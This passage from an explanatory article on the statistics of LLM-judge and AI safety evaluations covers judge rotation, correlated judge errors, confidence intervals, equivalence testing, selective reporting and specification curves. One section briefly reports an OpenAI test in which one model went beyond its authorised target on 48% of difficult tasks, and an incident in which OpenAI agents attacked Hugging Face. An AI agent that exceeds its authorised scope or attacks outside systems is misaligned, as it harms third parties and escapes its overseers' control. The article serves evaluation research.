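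| Method | MT-Bench | MindEval |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% | 20% |
| Random judge for each response | 33% | 0% |
| All five judges for each response | 27% | 0% |
| Rotation | 20% | 0% |

On MT-Bench, increasing the budget to 50 gradings per question lowered the rate to 0.2% for rotation but left it around 50% for one judge. The panel's top two models, Gemini and GPT-5.2, were only 0.03 points apart, so many of these changes swapped two models with nearly equal scores. On MindEval, any method with several judges was good enough.

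Zhu and colleagues leave open what to do when judges have different prices. Giving the cheapest judge more items would pull the overall average towards that judge's offset, but evaluators can prevent this by averaging each judge's scores separately, then averaging the results. In the worked example, if judge C graded 150 items and the other two graded 75 each, a plain average over all items would be 0.5 points too high. The average of the three judges' averages would not have this shift, and its standard error would be 0.17, compared with 0.16 for an equal split.

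### Pilots with too few judges

A pilot with one judge cannot provide an estimate of the variance due to judges, though software will still calculate a reliability coefficient from the data. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Claude Haiku 4.5 graded 180 answers against ten-point checklists. The coefficient, a standard measure of internal consistency, was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. In simulations with a constant error rate, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality. The coefficient would therefore give a team planning its budget almost no information about its judge.

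A pilot with two judges gives only a very rough estimate. In the worked example, the predicted standard error for three rotated judges would have been 0.75 if the pilot had included only judges A and B, or only B and C, but 1.62 if it had included only A and C. The evaluators would choose several judges in every case, so the choice of design is more dependable here than the predicted error.

### Judges that share errors

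The formulas divide the judge component by the number of judges, which is correct only if the judges' offsets are independent. Suppose three judges come from the same developer and share a leniency, which cannot be detected in the pilot because it shifts all their scores together. If this shared leniency has a standard deviation of 1 point across developers, the standard error for rotation is √(1.25 + 1²) = 1.50 instead of 1.12, and adding more judges from that developer could not bring it below 1.

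Several studies have measured how often judges make the same mistakes on individual items. As with related items, k judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ provide as much evidence as k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a ρ of 0.39, which made its nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.39).

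*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives similar results for ten open-weight judges, which were worth 3.51 independent judges on its main data and 2.89 on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. In samples of 100 response pairs from the main data, counting every judge's vote as independent evidence produced a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

These figures describe verdicts on individual items and do not translate directly into the error of an average. Mistakes that the judges share partly cancel over many items if they go in opposite directions, but they bias the average if most are false alarms.

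Choosing judges from different model families helps somewhat because their errors are less correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, the correlation between errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. The 21 judge configurations together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Anand found that open-weight judges disagreed about twice as much across families as within them, so a pilot with one family is likely to understate the variance due to judges. However, mixing families did not reduce the number of judges that Anand's comparisons needed.

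### A new model can change the components

A pilot's variance estimates apply only to the systems, items and judges it included. On MT-Bench, the judge component was 0.34 for GPT-5.2 and 0.95 for Qwen, and the response component was 0.27 for Qwen and about zero for Gemini and Claude. As a result, assigning judges at random was better than using all judges on each response for Qwen and Llama 3.3 70B, but worse for the three stronger models. A judge's strictness can also vary between benchmarks. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval.

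Anand tried to improve a benchmark by selecting items that had separated systems well. In a pilot with 15 systems, this raised the system component from 0.0027 to 0.6958, though the pilot was small and its two sets also differed in length. In the main study, systems accounted for 16.6% of the variance on items selected this way, less than the 19.2% on Arena-Hard, where Anand had not selected items. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share from systems fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% on three of the four item sets. A budget large enough to separate old models from new ones may therefore be far too small for comparing two new models.

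Messing warns that the projected gains for AILuminate, where the judges rated nearly all responses safe, do not carry over to other unsafe rates. A system with many more borderline responses would give the judges more to disagree about. Evaluators can guard against this by having every judge grade a few dozen of the new system's responses before rotating the judges over the rest. With three judges and 30 responses, that takes 90 gradings, and the team can then revise its estimates of the variance components before spending most of the budget.

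### A precise average of a biased panel

Rotation recovers the panel's average, but that average can be biased. In Zhu and colleagues' panel, each tested model was also one of its own judges. Gemini came first on MT-Bench with 8.75 points, ahead of GPT-5.2 with 8.72. When Gemini is removed as a judge, both models average 8.47 in the published scores. More questions would have shown more precisely which model this panel preferred, but would not have removed the effect of having Gemini as a judge.

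In Messing's comparison with nine human raters, pipelines with one judge, one prompt and one temperature agreed with the human majority on 76% of items on average, with a range of 66% to 84% depending on the settings. Averaging over judges and temperatures gave 80% agreement and outperformed 73% of the single pipelines. Averaging was therefore sensible for someone who didn't know which pipeline was best.

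Part of the budget has to go to human labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes that LLM judges grade every response and people grade a random subsample. People would grade more of the kinds of response where the judges predict human ratings poorly. Evaluators set each response's chance of being selected for human grading, so they can correct for it. The paper also shows how to calculate how many ratings of each kind a study needs.

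How much LLM judges save depends on how well they predict human scores. If ρ² is the squared correlation between the two, and the judges grade far more responses than people do, each human label can be worth up to 1 / (1 − ρ²) labels without a judge. With ρ² = 0.6, 200 human labels are as informative as 500 without a judge. With ρ² = 0.2, they are worth only 250, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends against using a judge when ρ² is below 0.2. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that correcting a judge with human labels gives a more precise estimate than using those labels alone only under some conditions. When a judge predicts human scores poorly, the money is better spent on having people grade more responses.

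## Checking whether a reported safety difference can be trusted

Most readers of a safety result cannot rerun the evaluation. They have to judge whether one system is safer than another from a system card (a developer's account of how it tested a model), a benchmark table or a paper.

OpenAI built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time.

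Chance is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between Sol and Astra. Even with 25 attempts per model, 12 failures would give Sol a Wilson interval of 30% to 67%, and no failures would give Astra an upper limit of 13%. The more useful questions are what the test represents and whether both models faced the same conditions. When a gap is only 2 or 3 percentage points, the error bars and how the results were selected matter just as much as those questions.

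### What the claim covers

A few days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The 0% result therefore supports a claim about situations like those in the test. OpenAI designed the test in response to an incident in which its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Such a test is a good way to check whether a developer has fixed a known problem, but it provides less evidence about problems nobody has seen yet.

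The choice of requests also limits what a safety result shows. In the system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI reports results on "Production Benchmarks", a set of conversations that represent challenging examples from real use. Because these are difficult cases, an unsafe rate of 5% on that set would not mean that 5% of ordinary conversations contain unsafe responses.

Wording can also make a claim sound more precise than it is. OpenAI describes Astra as "significantly safer" in higher-risk scenarios, which could mean a statistically significant difference or just a large one. Readers need the underlying numbers to tell which.

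### What stayed the same

A fair comparison uses the same test set, scaffold, safeguards, computing limits and grader for both systems. OpenAI specifies that Sol's 48% result came from running without production safeguards, so comparing it with Astra's result is fair only if Astra also ran without them.

When comparing a new model with an older one, it is safer to take both scores from the same card. If the older model's score comes from an older card, the gap may partly reflect changes to that model, the test or the judge. OpenAI notes in the GPT-5 card that its figures for earlier models come from their latest versions and may differ slightly from the figures at launch. The GPT-5.4 Thinking card has a similar note.

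Benchmarks change as well. *Benchmarks as Software*, an audit of the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.0, found defects in 28 of its 89 tasks. The scores of 19 agents rose by up to 12 percentage points on version 2.1, which corrected the tasks, although the agents' ranking hardly changed. An agent tested on version 2.1 could therefore seem much better than an equally capable one tested on version 2.0. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0, for which its maintainers removed eight tasks and fixed 19.

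The same audit found that switching scaffolds lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 pp on version 2.1. Allowing more time per task closed the gap, so the drop came from the time limit rather than the model's ability. The amount of memory available can also affect scores. Anthropic ran 227 problems from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, ten times each with different amounts of memory. Five times the usual amount raised the score by 1.54 pp, about as much as some published improvements.

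### Intervals that count only repeated runs

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 problems and runs each one five times. To calculate a 95% interval for the score, the evaluator randomly draws five results from the five attempts at each problem, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score. The evaluator repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval.

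Every draw uses the same 100 problems, so the interval shows only how much the score might change if the model attempted those problems again. A model that always solved the same 60 problems and failed the other 40 would get a zero-width interval at 60%. Its score on 100 other comparable problems could easily be 55% or 65%.

OpenAI used this kind of interval in the GPT-5 card, published in August 2025. Messing reports that the company resampled "model attempts per problem" and warned that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". A rerun-only interval is therefore best read as a lower bound on the uncertainty. Later cards may use another method, so readers should check the description in each one. Messing found similar intervals in MLE-bench and PaperBench, two tests of AI research skills, and no intervals at all in SWE-bench and Tau-bench.

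Variation between runs can by itself produce a gap as large as some published improvements. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, analysed 60,000 attempts by agents at SWE-bench tasks. A system's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used, and the standard deviation exceeded 1.5 points even at temperature zero. If two equally good systems are each run once, and each system's scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, chance will produce a gap of at least 2 points about a third of the time. The researchers conclude that published improvements of 2 to 3 points may be noise.

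### The Terminal-Bench 2.0 reanalysis

In *Terminal-Bench*, Merrill et al. introduced version 2.0 of the benchmark, whose 89 tasks each have their own computer environment and tests that check the result. Messing reanalysed 22,198 attempts at these tasks by 17 models with six scaffolds, and ranked the models by their scores with one scaffold, Terminus 2.

The leaderboard's intervals, which account only for variation between reruns, separate 4 of the 16 adjacent pairs in this ranking. Messing's wider intervals, which also account for the choice of tasks and scaffold, separate none of them.

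Messing estimates that the choice of scaffold shifts a model's score relative to other models with a standard deviation of 3.5 pp. For the difference between two models tested with one scaffold, the standard deviation is √2 × 3.5, or 4.9 pp. The choice of scaffold alone could therefore produce a gap of almost 10 pp (two standard deviations), even with an unlimited number of tasks.

Whether to use the wider interval depends on the claim. Someone who will use Terminus 2 can treat the scaffold as fixed and leave out its effect, but still needs to include the variation from the choice of tasks. Someone who wants to know which model is the better agent in general needs to include both sources of variation.

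The result also applies only to neighbours in the ranking, which tend to have similar scores, so models further apart may still differ clearly. Overlapping intervals also don't prove that two models are equally good. If two independent scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals separate only when the gap exceeds 3.9 standard errors, but a gap of 2.8 is already statistically significant. Calculating an interval for the difference itself avoids this problem.

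### Whether both systems answered the same items

A confidence interval for the difference between two configurations should account for the items they share. Gringras found that the ReAct scaffold lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 pp compared with direct calls. Treating the two sets of answers as independent gives a 95% interval of −1.7 to +0.2 pp, which includes zero. But both configurations were run on the same items, and an analysis that accounts for this gives an interval of −1.2 to −0.2 pp, which excludes zero and makes the difference statistically significant.

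Two systems tested on the same list of scenarios may still face different items. An automated auditor writes its messages in response to each system's replies, so the conversations may be quite different. The same is true of attacks that rewrite a request after every refusal. In these cases, part of the difficulty differs between systems, so the comparison needs several independent runs of the auditor or attack.

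### Equivalence testing

The ReAct result is statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.017 after correction for multiple comparisons. But a difference can be significant and still too small to matter. To check whether this one was, Gringras used an equivalence test with a margin of ±2 percentage points, chosen as the smallest difference that might affect a deployment decision.

The method uses two one-sided tests, one for whether the data rule out a loss of 2 pp or more and one for whether they rule out a gain of that size. If both succeed at the 5% level, the two configurations count as equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within ±2 pp.

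Gringras's data include all four possible combinations of results:

| Comparison with direct calls | Change | 90% interval | Clearly different from zero? | Within ±2 pp? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, all benchmarks | −0.8 pp | −1.2 to −0.3 | Yes | Yes |
| ReAct, BBQ | −0.2 pp | −0.7 to +0.3 | No | Yes |
| Map-reduce, sycophancy | +0.2 pp | −1.5 to +2.1 | No | Not established |
| ReAct, XSTest and OR-Bench | −5.2 pp | −6.4 to −4.1 | Yes | No |

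The changes in the second and third rows are both close to zero and not significant, so a developer could report either as "no significant difference." But only the BBQ interval is narrow enough to rule out a difference of 2 pp.

The equivalence margin also needs scrutiny. With a margin of ±1 pp, the pooled ReAct effect would no longer count as equivalent, because its interval extends to −1.19 pp. The relative increase in unsafe answers from a 2 pp drop also depends on the starting rate. A fall from 98% to 96% safe doubles the number of unsafe answers, while a fall from 70% to 68% increases it by about 7%. Fixing the margin in advance, for example through preregistration, at least prevents the developer from choosing one that suits the result.

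### How many configurations the evaluators tried

Suppose a developer tests 27 equally good versions of a model and publishes only the highest score. Chance inflates that score, as it does for attack configurations. If the random errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest of 27 scores is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean. The table shows how this gap grows with the number of versions, and how large it would be if the scores had a standard deviation of 2 pp.

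| Versions tried | Best score above the mean, in standard deviations | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 pp |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 pp |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 pp |
| 27 | 2.00 | 4.0 pp |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.0 pp |

The number 27 comes from Singh and colleagues (2025), whom Messing cites. They report that Meta tested that many private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before launch and made only the top scorer public. The variants may have differed in quality, in which case part of the winner's lead was real, but the table gives only the gain from luck.

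Messing estimated how much luck could affect Chatbot Arena ratings, which are measured in Elo points. The first column of results uses a sample of 4,676 matches. The second projects those results to 3,464 votes per model, the median at launch.

| Who decides the matches | Sample | Projected to 3,464 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Human voters | 45 | 10 |
| One judge with one prompt | 56 | 41 |
| Three judges with five prompts each | 32 | 7 |

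A 41-point advantage means winning about 56% of matches against an equally good opponent. When people judge the matches, collecting more votes removes most of this advantage. This doesn't work when a single judge model with a single prompt decides every match, because the same quirks affect every result.

Selection can also happen across tests, even with only two models. A card that compares two equally safe models on 20 independent tests has a 64% chance of containing at least one difference that is significant at the 5% level, and a summary may mention only that one. Readers should look for the number of models, prompts, judges and tests that the developer tried, and for a final result on items that the developer did not use to select among them.

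### Specification curves

Researchers also choose among ways to analyse the same data. Messing cites Baumann and colleagues (2025), who studied research that uses language models to label text. They found that a dishonest researcher could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects by choosing a suitable model and prompt.

A specification curve shows how much a conclusion depends on such choices. The researcher lists the defensible options, runs the analysis with every combination, and plots the estimates in order of size. Gringras's main curve varied three choices:

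- all four benchmarks, or all except sycophancy, or all except XSTest and OR-Bench;
- all six models, or all except Claude Opus 4.6, or all except DeepSeek;
- unreadable answers counted as unsafe, or left out.

This gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 specifications. Map-reduce significantly lowered the odds of a safe answer in all 18, by 27% to 49%. The multi-agent effect was significant in 15 and the ReAct effect in 12, but ReAct raised the odds in some of those 12 and lowered them in others.

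A larger exploratory curve varied nine choices over five models, which gave 384 specifications. Map-reduce appeared in 256 of them and significantly lowered safety in 233. Gringras also reports that the multi-agent scaffold significantly improved safety in 74.2% of the exploratory specifications, although the main analysis found a loss of 0.8 percentage points. The direction of the map-reduce effect is therefore much more reliable than that of the multi-agent effect.

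The specifications reuse the same data, so 18 significant results are not equivalent to 18 independent studies. The curve also covers only the choices that the researcher varied. Gringras's plan listed 29, and the main curve left out one of the most important, the method of detecting refusals. The table shows what the switch from keywords to the registered judge did to four exploratory findings:

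| Finding | Keywords | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Change in excessive refusals under map-reduce | −15.3 pp | −13.7 pp |
| Change in exact three-way agreement | −28.6 pp | 0.0 pp |
| Change in DeepSeek's responses to borderline requests | −14.2 pp | +3.6 pp |
| Model calls within the scaffold that leaked information | 39.3% | 4.4% |

Only the first finding stayed roughly the same. A fifth finding, which sorted the models into three distinct types, held up for clear-cut requests but not for borderline ones. Some of the errors occur because a scaffolded model may reason at length before it refuses, and the keyword classifier can misclassify this reasoning as partial compliance.

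The judge is more credible than the keywords, but Gringras did not check it against human labels. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the judge on 94.7% of 3,451 graded records (kappa 0.86). GPT-5.2 agreed with it much less (kappa 0.49) in a separate check on about 50 responses, weighted towards longer ones. A specification curve also cannot reveal a mistake that affects every specification. For example, Gringras's curve did not reveal that the text-matching rule in the tests of commercial frameworks treated the pronoun "I" as an answer letter.

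### An invented comparison, from headline to verdict

Suppose a developer announces that its new model gives 40% fewer unsafe responses than the old one. The system card reports unsafe rates of 3.0% for the new model and 5.0% for the old one, each with an interval of ±0.3 percentage points. Both models answered the same 400 requests five times each, and one judge graded all 4,000 responses.

The requests are direct questions in English, so the result does not cover attacks or agents. The developer tested both models in the same month, using the same settings and judge prompt, so the conditions were fair. The headline gives a relative change, but the absolute difference is 2 percentage points.

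A footnote explains that the ±0.3 pp covers only repeated runs. For a claim about comparable requests, the uncertainty depends on how often the models fail on the same items. If nearly every request gives the same result in all five runs, two extremes are possible:

- The new model fails only on requests where the old one also failed. The standard error of the difference is then 0.7 pp, and the improvement is clearly significant.
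- The two models never fail on the same request. The standard error is then 1.4 pp, and the improvement is not significant.

The published rates fit both cases, so the reader needs the results for each item. Suppose the old model was unsafe on 20 requests, the new one on 12, and both on 6. The models' results differ on 14 + 6 = 20 requests, or 5% of the 400. The standard error is √((0.05 − 0.02²) / 400), or 1.1 pp, and the 95% interval for the reduction runs from −0.2 to 4.2 pp.

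According to the card, the team also tried five system prompts with the new model and kept the safest. If the five prompts were equally safe and their measured rates varied with a standard deviation of 0.5 pp, the best would look about 0.6 pp safer than it is. Correcting for this would shrink the estimated reduction to 1.4 pp, with an interval of roughly −0.8 to 3.6 pp.

Finally, the gap between the models might differ under another judge. If the gap varies between comparable judges with a standard deviation of 1 pp, the total standard error is √(1.1² + 1²), or 1.5 pp, and the interval widens to about −1.5 to 4.3 pp.

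The developer has good evidence that the new model gave fewer unsafe responses to these 400 requests, according to this judge. It has not shown that the new model is safer on comparable requests, nor that the two models are equivalent, since a reduction of 4 pp is still possible. The claim is worth testing again with the chosen prompt, several judges and new requests. If the true reduction is 2 pp and the models disagree as often as before, about 970 requests would give an 80% chance of detecting it, before allowing for differences between judges.

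### What a report should disclose

- The requests, users and conditions that the claim covers, and the smallest difference that would matter.
- The exact versions of the models, scaffolds, safeguards and test set, with any limits on time, memory and output length.
- The number of items and attempts, with results for each item and a count of excluded or unreadable responses.
- The sources of variation that each interval includes: runs, items, prompts, judges or scaffolds.
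- The judge model, its full instructions, and its misses and false alarms against human labels for each system.
- Every model version, prompt, judge, attack setting and analysis that the evaluators tried, and whether they tested the final choice on new items.
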